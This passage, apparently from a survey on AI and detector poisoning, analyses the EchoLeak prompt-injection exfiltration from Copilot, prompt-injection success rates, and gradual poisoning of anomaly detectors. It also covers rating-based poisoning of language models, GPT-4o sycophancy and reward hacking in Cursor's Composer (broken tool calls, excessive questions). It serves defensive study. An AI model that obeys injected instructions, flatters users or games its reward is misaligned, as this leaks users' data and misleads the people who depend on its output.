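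*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began when an outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail. Later the employee asked Copilot about something else, and its search returned the e-mail along with internal documents. The e-mail contained instructions to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of a picture. Copilot included that picture in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the picture, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

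"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something for which its search selected the e-mail. The attacker could then obtain anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any documents it had retrieved.

### Instructions and data in the same text

The model's input consists of several pieces,

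$$x = (s,\; q,\; r_1, \dots, r_n),$$

where $s$ is Microsoft's standing instructions, $q$ the employee's question and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the retrieved documents. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around the documents that came from outside, and train the model to ignore any orders between those labels. But the labels are also just tokens. The model has learned to respect them most of the time, and no rule in the program makes it do so.

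Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that free-form language does not allow such strict checking.

Filtering out suspicious e-mails is hard too, because ordinary business e-mail is full of instructions. A legitimate message might say, "Please send the signed contract to the Lyon office by Friday." Aim worded its e-mail as if the instructions were meant for the human recipient, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.

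A year before the discovery, Weber and Franke expected attackers to use prompt injection mostly against public chatbots, to embarrass a space agency. They proposed that people review the chatbot's answers. Copilot was open only to employees, but an outsider could reach it by e-mail. The data left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen, before a reviewer could have stopped it.

### The fix

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published the details, and customers did not have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Microsoft is best placed to check because it runs the service, but outsiders cannot verify its statement.

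Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming external content, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some answers. These changes make the known attack route harder to use, but the model still receives instructions and data in one sequence.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of the attack. These ratings are reasoned guesses, because they state that they ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests". They expect that labelling external text would hinder the injection but not reliably prevent the leak. They think a strict limit on the sites from which the browser may load pictures would have prevented the leak.

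That fits the programmer Simon Willison's explanation. In a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, he argues that data theft of this kind needs three things: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An office assistant that can't read the user's files or incoming mail is not much use, so the natural place to intervene is the assistant's ability to send data out.

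Microsoft has also developed a system called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as using information flow control. Such systems generally track where each piece of text came from and use ordinary program code to enforce rules about where it may go. One rule might prevent an assistant that has read an outside e-mail from sending internal data out. The rule works even if the model is completely fooled, but it would also stop a salesperson's assistant from sending a price list to a customer who asked for one.

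Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 that also let an attacker steal data by sending an e-mail, though the user had to click a link. A later injection flaw received the same severity score as EchoLeak, 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), again with no known exploitation.

### How often injected instructions still work

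In a large public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models working as agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 per cent, succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. Such contests continue, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

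These percentages include weak attempts, so a practised attacker would succeed more often. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 using only strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, nine times the rate in the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also gives the results for repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$.

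| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. Claude Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. A company therefore can't judge its risk from a single figure for the model it uses.

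Newer models resist these attacks better, at least according to their makers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of those hidden in material that an agent processes. The two tests used different attacks, but the model still appears more vulnerable to instructions in outside material.

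Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the previous model, Opus 4.8. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 2.3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Real attackers also keep looking for methods the test didn't cover.

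A low success rate protects an individual user much better than it protects users as a group, because e-mail costs almost nothing to send. If the 2 per cent rate held in real mailboxes, which nobody has established, an attacker who e-mailed 10,000 employees would succeed about 200 times.

### A wrong map and a leaked file

Firefly would corrupt a prediction, and the harm comes when somebody acts on the false map. A report from the ground or the next satellite pass can still correct it. EchoLeak exposed live data, which no later correction can recover, and the answer on the employee's screen could still have been accurate. Deduplication and differential privacy would not have prevented the leak, because the model had never trained on the leaked files.

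Proof of origin also helps much less with e-mail. A valid signature would show that a picture came from Aqua, which is nearly all a fire service needs to know. Signing an e-mail shows who sent it, but the assistant still has to read messages from strangers, and an attacker may control a colleague's account.

Both kinds of input can remain in the system after the attack. The e-mail stays in the mailbox, where a later search may retrieve it again. The forged pass goes into the archive and may be used to train a later fire detector, so an operator who discovers a forgery has to remove it from the archive as well as withdraw the alert.

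## Anomaly detectors that retrain on live data: gradual poisoning

Many anomaly detectors retrain often, so forged data can reach the next version quickly. An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when data differs too much from it. It doesn't need examples of faults or attacks, but it has to be retrained as normal data changes. Traffic to a web server, for example, changes with the time of day. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) mentions an industrial testbed that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one.

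Operators therefore retrain on recent data. They can exclude data that raised an alarm, which keeps out large, sudden falsifications. But falsified data just inside the alarm limit still gets in and shifts the limit slightly, so the attacker's next item can go slightly further. Security researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the story of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up slowly.

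The attacker only has to send data that the detector accepts, because the operator's system then adds it to the training set. Unlike the insider who poisoned a fixed archive, this attacker doesn't need write access to the training data.

### How far one point can move the mean

The clearest analysis concerns a simple detector that keeps the mean $c$ of $n$ data points and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a fixed radius $r$ from $c$. Kloft and Laskov (2010) note in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that this method is popular for spotting attacks on computer networks because it can check more than three gigabits of traffic a second.

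They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add points but not change existing ones. Knowing the data is plausible, because anyone who can watch the traffic on its way to a server sees roughly the same data the detector receives.

The attacker wants the detector to accept some point $A$ that now lies outside the radius. The attacker does best by placing each false point on the line from $c$ to $A$, exactly $r$ from the mean, the farthest a point can be without raising an alarm. Let $D$ be the distance the mean has moved, measured in radii.

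Suppose first that the detector gives every new point the same weight, so that older data gradually loses its influence:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c).$$

Each false point $x$ is a distance $r$ from $c$, so it moves the mean by $r/n$. After $i$ false points, $D = i/n$.

If the detector instead keeps every point it has ever accepted, each false point has to compete with a larger crowd. The $k$-th one moves the mean by only $r/(n+k)$, and the total is

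$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the mean by three radii takes 3,000 false points if the detector discards old data and about 19,000 if it keeps all of it, and the difference grows with the distance. But discarding old data also lets the detector adapt. A detector that keeps all its data responds less and less to new data, whether false or genuine, which is why Kloft and Laskov consider it unrealistic.

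The difficulty of the attack also depends on which old point the detector discards for each new one. The figure of 3,000 still holds on average if the detector discards a point at random. A sliding window, which discards the oldest point, is easier to attack. At first, every point that leaves the window is a genuine one from around the original mean. As the mean moves, the gap between these points and the false ones replacing them grows, so the steps get larger. The last column of the table shows this case under the same assumptions.

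| Distance the mean has to move | False points needed if the detector keeps everything | If it drops a random point | If it drops the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 | about 690 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 | about 2,670 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old point closest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the attack still progressed linearly, and with high-dimensional data it was about as fast as with random removal.

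Suppose a version of the battery detector raises an alarm for cold as well as heat. It has a mean of 20 °C and a fixed radius of 6 °C, so it accepts anything from 14 to 26 °C. An attacker who controls the sensor wants it to accept 30 °C, so the mean must rise by two-thirds of the radius, to 24 °C. With $n = 1{,}000$ and equal weights, this takes about 670 false readings. The first is 26 °C, and each later one can be 0.006 °C higher than the last. At one reading every ten minutes, the attack takes less than five days.

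### When genuine data pulls the mean back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a web server most requests come from other people, and their requests pull the mean back towards its original position. Suppose a share $v$ of the incoming points is false. A false point moves the mean forward by $r/n$. A genuine point lies, on average, at the original mean, so it moves the mean back by $D\,r/n$. The two effects balance when

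$$v = (1-v)\,D, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The mean approaches this limit but never passes it, however long the attack lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee than for a detector that keeps all its data, which a patient attacker can eventually defeat. To move the mean by three radii, an attacker would have to supply 75 per cent of the data.

The result assumes that the detector goes on learning from every genuine point, even one that now lies outside its radius. Kloft and Laskov themselves call this assumption rather artificial in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a longer report on the same work. The battery example shows how quickly it becomes a problem. The figures below assume that genuine temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C.

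| Share of readings from the attacker | Mean levels off at | Highest temperature accepted | Genuine readings outside the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 26 °C | 0.3% |
| 5% | 20.3 °C | 26.3 °C | 0.3% |
| 20% | 21.5 °C | 27.5 °C | 1.2% |
| 40% | 24 °C | 30 °C | 16% |
| 50% | 26 °C | 32 °C | 50% |
| 75% | 38 °C | 44 °C | nearly all |

Most operators would not retrain the detector on readings that raised an alarm. But the genuine readings it starts to reject are the coldest, which pull the mean back the most. With those readings excluded from training, the mean can move well past the calculated limit.

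The same column also suggests a defence. A successful attack makes the detector reject genuine data, so the operator sees more false alarms. Kloft and Laskov propose a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$. If the detector exceeds it, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the automatic learning. With this rule the shift stays below

$$D \le \frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)},$$

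even if the detector learns nothing from the points it rejects. For $v$ = 20 per cent and $\alpha$ = 0.5 per cent, the limit is 0.256 radii, compared with 0.25 before. The battery attack would end sooner than that, since a shift of only 0.8 °C is enough to push false alarms above 0.5 per cent.

This is a real proof, but it assumes that genuine data stays centred on the original mean, whereas operators usually retrain because genuine data moves. An ageing battery also causes false alarms, which will continue if the operator goes back to an old version of the detector.

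The limit on the attacker's share is also much more plausible for a website than for a sensor. A single sender does not normally account for a fifth of the traffic to a busy site, but someone who has taken over a temperature sensor supplies all of its readings, so $v = 1$ and the limit does not hold.

Finally, someone has to estimate how many of the alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate this reliably. The detector then no longer learns from new data immediately, which is close to the gated retraining that Weber and Franke recommend.

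### Fifteen per cent of the traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 ordinary requests to a German research institute's web server and on 69 attacks of 20 kinds, which they generated with a standard security-testing tool. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences in it. To poison the detector, an attacker would have to send requests that have very specific content but don't cause errors. Kloft and Laskov suggest putting this content in the body of a type of request that doesn't need a body, because a server should ignore it there.

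When the attacker supplied all the new data, the mean moved about half as fast as the formula for equal weights predicts, since real requests can only approximate the ideal false points. Replacing at most 35 per cent of the training points was still enough for every attack tested, because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's limit, compared with three radii in the example above.

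Solving $D = v/(1-v)$ for $v$ gives the minimum share of the traffic that an attacker must supply, which ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent depending on the attack. The simulation covered only one case, an exploit against Microsoft's web server software with a predicted minimum of 15.2 per cent. The attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16, consistent with the prediction.

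Supplying 15 per cent of a busy site's requests would be expensive, as Kloft and Laskov point out, and most attackers want to make money. But a small company's server may get so few requests that one rented computer could supply that share.

### Junk traffic on a backbone network

Many detectors learn more than a mean. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied one that monitors a whole backbone network, the long-distance links that connect regional networks. Their data were five-minute averages of the traffic on 54 links in Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes.

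The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Data crossing the country passes over several links, so the traffic on those links rises and falls together. Four directions are enough to describe nearly all the normal variation across the 54 links. The detector calculates how much of each new measurement lies outside these directions and raises an alarm if the amount is too large.

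The attacker in the study controls one node and plans to flood a target with traffic. For a week beforehand, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route so that the detector learns to treat strong variation on that route as normal.

For example, suppose links A and B always carry nearly the same traffic, each averaging 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. Plotted against each other, their measurements lie close to the diagonal, so PCA uses the diagonal as the normal direction. A flood that adds 10 units to B alone moves the measurement 7.1 units away from that line.

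Now the attacker adds junk traffic to B, either 0 or 20 units at random in each interval. B's average traffic rises by 10 per cent, but its variance doubles, and the line tilts from 45 to about 58 degrees. If we ignore the change in the average, the same flood is now only 5.3 units from the line. Adding a steady 10 units would not have tilted the line, because PCA uses only variation around the average.

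When trained on clean data, the Abilene detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. That share doubled when the attacker raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 4 per cent, and it reached 24 per cent when the increase was 10 per cent. In these tests, the attacker added more junk traffic whenever the node's own traffic was above average. Switching the junk on and off at random, as in the example with two links, worked less well.

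Even the poisoned detector caught three floods out of four, which many attackers would consider too risky. When the attacker poisoned it more gradually, increasing the traffic by 5 per cent from week to week over three weeks, the chance of evading detection rose to 50 per cent. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a related summary, reports that gradual attacks need far less junk traffic and take only moderately longer.

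Letting the detector learn more than four directions did not help. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues presented ANTIDOTE, a detector that uses robust statistics instead. To find the main directions, it measures spread with medians rather than variances. This is the same idea as replacing the mean with the median in the battery alarm, and it probably has the same weakness against many moderate values.

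### Does physics protect a water plant?

False data ought to be harder to hide in an industrial plant than in network traffic, which can take almost any form. A plant's measurements depend on each other, and a detector can learn how. For example, something is wrong if a sensor reports that the water level in a tank is falling while the inlet is open and the outlet is shut.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this idea on recordings from a small but real water-treatment plant that a Singapore university built for security research. The recordings cover 11 days, with 51 measurements and equipment states logged every second, and include 36 staged attacks. In a typical attack, a falsified sensor reading shows a full tank as nearly empty, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows.

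Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.2 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1.

They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the network, its parameters and the retraining schedule, but also imposed three constraints. The controller and the detector received the same false readings, so the attacker couldn't send an alarming value to the controller and a harmless one to the detector. The detector trained only on data that hadn't raised an alarm. The retrained detector also had to keep working normally on clean data, because many false alarms would reveal the attack.

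The simpler of their two methods starts with readings that the detector accepts and tries moving them half the remaining distance towards the planned attack. If this raises an alarm, it tries a smaller step. Whenever a step succeeds, the detector retrains on the new readings, and the next step starts from there. The other method calculates backwards through the training process to find the change in the false readings that would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack. It can find solutions that the simpler method misses, but each step took over a minute in their tests, compared with about a second for the simpler method.

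Ten of the recorded attacks suited this kind of attacker. Neither method could make the detector accept any of them at full strength, which is not very surprising because most of them set a sensor far outside its normal range. In one attack, the reading rose to 1.8, while the highest normal value was 1.

Kravchik and Shabtai then weakened the attacks until four of them worked, at strengths between 0.35 and 0.55. For three of these, adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the poisoning. The fourth needed no poisoning because the weakened attack never exceeded the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocked it.

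They concluded that physical data is hard to poison because its parts depend so closely on each other. They also suggested that their network's small size helped, because it made it hard to change the network's response to one attack without also changing its response to normal data.

### The same plant two years later

The 2022 paper extends this work, and its results are very different. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks on the same plant's water-level sensors and succeeded with all seven in at least some settings.

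The most important setting was the number of consecutive measurements the detector examines at once. With two, the simple method needed 1 to 11 false samples per attack, each a whole stretch of falsified signal. With 10, 20 or 30, six of the seven attacks still succeeded, though one of them took up to 39 samples.

The additional sensors no longer stopped the poisoning. For two attacks on the first tank, the detector used the same four signals that had stopped it in 2020, but both attacks worked at every sequence length with the simple method.

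Several things changed between the two studies, so it's hard to say which made the difference. The recordings don't contain the true water levels during the attacks, so in the later study Kravchik and colleagues applied the same kinds of manipulation to clean recordings. The strongest manipulation moved a reading by the full width of its normal range, but some values in the original attacks were more extreme. The researchers also changed the network's final layer and trained it differently.

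One remark in the later paper suggests how to reconcile the two. In tests on artificial signals, the methods could make the detector accept any attack that its final layer allowed, given unlimited time, but the researchers stopped after 300 attempts for practical reasons. The detector they tested in 2020 probably resisted because poisoning it would have taken too long, and the time needed depends heavily on how the operator sets up the detector. They also explain that an attacker can't wait forever, because the plant's normal drift may make earlier false data useless and a slower attack gives a human operator more time to notice something.

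### A plant that reacts to the poison

Another limitation of recorded data is that it doesn't react to false readings. In a running plant, the controller also receives every false reading and opens or closes valves in response, which changes the other measurements. To include this feedback, Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used to test control systems.

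In one attack, the attacker makes a sensor overstate the flow out of the separator vessel for nearly three hours. The controller closes the valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the attacker stops, the sensor reports the true flow, which is now much too low. The controller opens the valve wide, the liquid rushes into the next vessel, and the plant shuts down because that vessel is too full. By then the sensor is working correctly, and the fault appears in the next vessel.

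The false readings used to poison the detector before the attack also disturb the plant. After four rounds of poisoning, the simulated plant shut down more often and in response to smaller manipulations, which could have ended the attack too early. The attacker therefore needed two more models. One predicted how the other measurements would respond to a false reading, so that the whole pattern would look plausible to the detector. The other predicted whether the plant was about to shut down, and the attacker waited for a safe moment before each step.

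With this help, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 false samples. In three of them, alarms fell to zero, from 276, 73 and 133. In the separator attack, they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to be of much use.

The attacker had the major advantage of a simulator to practise on. Training the model that predicts shutdowns took hundreds or thousands of trial attacks for each scenario, and nobody could run that many on a real chemical plant. An attacker with a state's resources might build a good simulation, but would have to know the plant very well.

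Kravchik and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the detector. To test what happens without this knowledge, they calculated false data for an autoencoder and used it against a different type of network. All 70 attempts failed. The second network's error on the planned attack still fell by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alarm. Keeping the design secret is useful, but a detector with a higher alarm threshold might have missed some of these attacks.

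### Making the slow route longer

The easiest defence is to lower the alarm threshold, which shortens every step the attacker can take. In the simple detector this means a smaller $r$, so the attacker needs correspondingly more false points. A lower threshold usually causes more false alarms, but Kravchik and colleagues found that at the water plant it could be as low as 0.05 without causing any, so the original 0.2 was higher than necessary.

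Examining longer sequences also helps, because the attacker has to make more consecutive readings consistent with each other. The detector lost little accuracy with longer sequences. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.846 with single measurements to about 0.83 with sequences of 10 to 30.

The most promising result came from running two detectors at once, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raising an alarm if either detected an anomaly. In a test on artificial signals, an attack of medium strength needed 8 false samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together. For a slightly weaker attack the numbers were 5, 3 and 12, so the benefit varies a great deal. The combination was tested only with the simple method and hasn't been shown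 to work as well on real plant data.

Plants often install spare sensors in case one breaks, but the spares are a less certain protection against an attacker. Someone who can reach one sensor can probably reach the spare beside it, since both are behind the same lock and often come from the same supplier. A measurement taken elsewhere in the plant and sent over a separate connection would give more protection.

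None of these measures deals with the basic problem that each version of the detector sets the standard for the next one's training data. In the battery example, each false reading is only 0.006 °C above the previous one, far less than ordinary sensor noise, so a test that compares each version with its predecessor would find nothing, but after 670 readings the mean is 4 °C higher than at the start. An operator can detect this rise by keeping an old version that somebody has examined and comparing every new version with it. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is drift or poisoning, but an engineer who has to approve the new version might be able to work that out from the battery's age, its charging record and a second thermometer.

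## Language models that learn from users: Cursor's Composer and the rating experiment

When a company trains a language model on its users' reactions, strangers supply part of the next version's training data by talking to the model and judging its answers. The operator of a self-updating anomaly detector has much the same problem.

### Tay and the flattering GPT-4o

The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and said would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users sent it abusive messages, it began posting abuse itself, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

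Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the worst were copies of what users had told it to say with the phrase "repeat after me". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft had built this function in, and people on the message board 4chan organised its abuse. If the function was built in, Tay didn't have to learn anything from users to produce those tweets.

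Other offensive remarks came without such a command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered with a claim about Hitler. The Verge took replies like this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. But the remark could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay before its release. Someone would have had to ask Tay the same question before and after the abuse to find out. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned.

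A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a better example of learning from users, although there was no attacker. OpenAI finished releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

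OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training rewards answers according to several signals, and that this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to them. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

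OpenAI did not find the problem in its tests before release. The model did well on the standard test sets, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Such user trials measure the share of thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that has learned to earn more of them will tend to do well, just as a model trained on a corrupted archive scores well on test data from the same archive.

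### A new Composer every five hours

In 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, made its users' reactions a much more direct part of training. Its model Composer writes and edits programs on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained the model on live use. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's actions more likely if a high reward follows them and less likely if a low one does.

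Software in the editor records how programmers respond to what Composer does, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions with the current version. Its programs convert the responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't list the signals they use, though part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes. Cursor then uses the rewards to update the model's parameters and runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting again. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions of Composer in a day.

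Cursor had already used this method for Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

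$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model earns more by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent. The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

The rule for updating the parameters explains why Cursor releases new versions so often. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, let $R(s,a)$ be the reward, and let $J$ be the average reward. The direction in which to move the parameters is

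$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ has to cover actions that the current model takes. After an update, the stored records describe the behaviour of an earlier model and become less useful with every further update. Cursor can only get fresh records by releasing the new version to users. For Tab, each round of releasing a version and collecting records took one and a half to two hours.

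This makes Cursor's method difficult to combine with gated retraining, which Weber and Franke recommend for space missions. Cursor tests each version before release, but if it held each one back for a week while people examined the data, it would have one round of learning a week instead of more than thirty. Relying on fresh data does help security in one way, because false reactions drop out after one or two rounds of training, whereas false telemetry can sit in an archive for years. However, the false reactions still affect the parameters until later training reverses the effect.

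In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, real-time training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. Its edits stayed in users' programs 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or error margins. Flattery is less likely to get a programmer to keep an edit than to get a thumbs-up. But a programmer will also keep code with a security hole if the code works and nobody notices the hole.

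Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the next version of Composer started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company. The training data that company chose therefore shapes Composer, as does the data from Cursor's users.

### Two faults in the reward

Training can raise the reward in ways the designers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

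The first involved broken tool calls. Composer often has to call a program, for example to read a file, and sometimes it writes the call incorrectly. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task. A genuine attempt then scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while a discarded broken call counts as 0. Training therefore favoured broken calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

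The second fault led Composer to ask users too many questions. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so asking for clarification was safer than making a risky edit. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward gave Composer no reason to return to editing once it had asked enough. The share of answers with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

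Both faults emerged from the training process itself, and Jackson and colleagues describe no attack by a user. They argue that reward hacking is more likely to be noticed with live users, because a model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, while a person who needs working code will complain. This is convincing for broken tool calls, but less so for faults that users don't see or that they like, as many did with one in the GPT-4o update. Reward hacking isn't limited to training on live data. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor warned that training on artificial tasks had led to more of it in Composer 2.5.

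An attacker wouldn't need a fault in the reward. In the simplified version of Tab, suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 20 per cent of the time. The average reward for showing it is −0.05, so the model learns not to. If the attacker's accounts supply 7 per cent of the cases and accept it every time, the overall acceptance rate becomes

$$0.93 \times 0.20 + 0.07 \times 1 \approx 0.256,$$

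which is just enough to make showing it worthwhile. Seven per cent would be an enormous number of cases for ordinary web code, since Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In code that uses an obscure library, a few accounts might be enough. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and an attacker wouldn't know it exactly.

### An attacker who can ask and rate but not write

This attacker has to wait for the model to make the insecure suggestion. That limit is one reason many people considered training on user ratings fairly safe. Earlier studies of poisoned ratings mostly let the attacker control both the question and the answer, which is more control than a chatbot customer has.

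In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with an ordinary user's access. The attacker chooses the prompt and rates the answer the model writes. The company later trains the model on the ratings from all users. The attacker wants the new version to give a false or harmful answer when other people ask a normal question.

The attacker writes a prompt that offers the model an ordinary answer and a false one and makes it choose between them at random, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false answer appears. In a second version, the prompt also contains the question the attacker expects other people to ask, so that training connects the false answer with that question.

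Models are quite good at choosing at random. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of trials, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave it in 47 per cent. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot of the same size, included the false answer in 68 per cent of its responses, sometimes with other text around it.

### Learning from ratings: KTO and DPO

Hillel and colleagues trained their models with two common methods that learn directly from ratings. Both compare the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed copy from before training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculate

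$$r_\theta(x,y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is zero if training has not changed the probability of the answer, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs one answer and one rating, $f = 1$ for a thumbs-up and $f = -1$ for a thumbs-down. In the form that Hillel and colleagues use, it minimises

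$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big].$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ also produced the small fault detector's probabilities. The term $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers to this prompt have moved overall from the reference model's. The loss falls when well-rated answers become more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The setting $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the experiment, controls how soon the effect levels off.

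DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs two answers to the same prompt, of which the user preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$:

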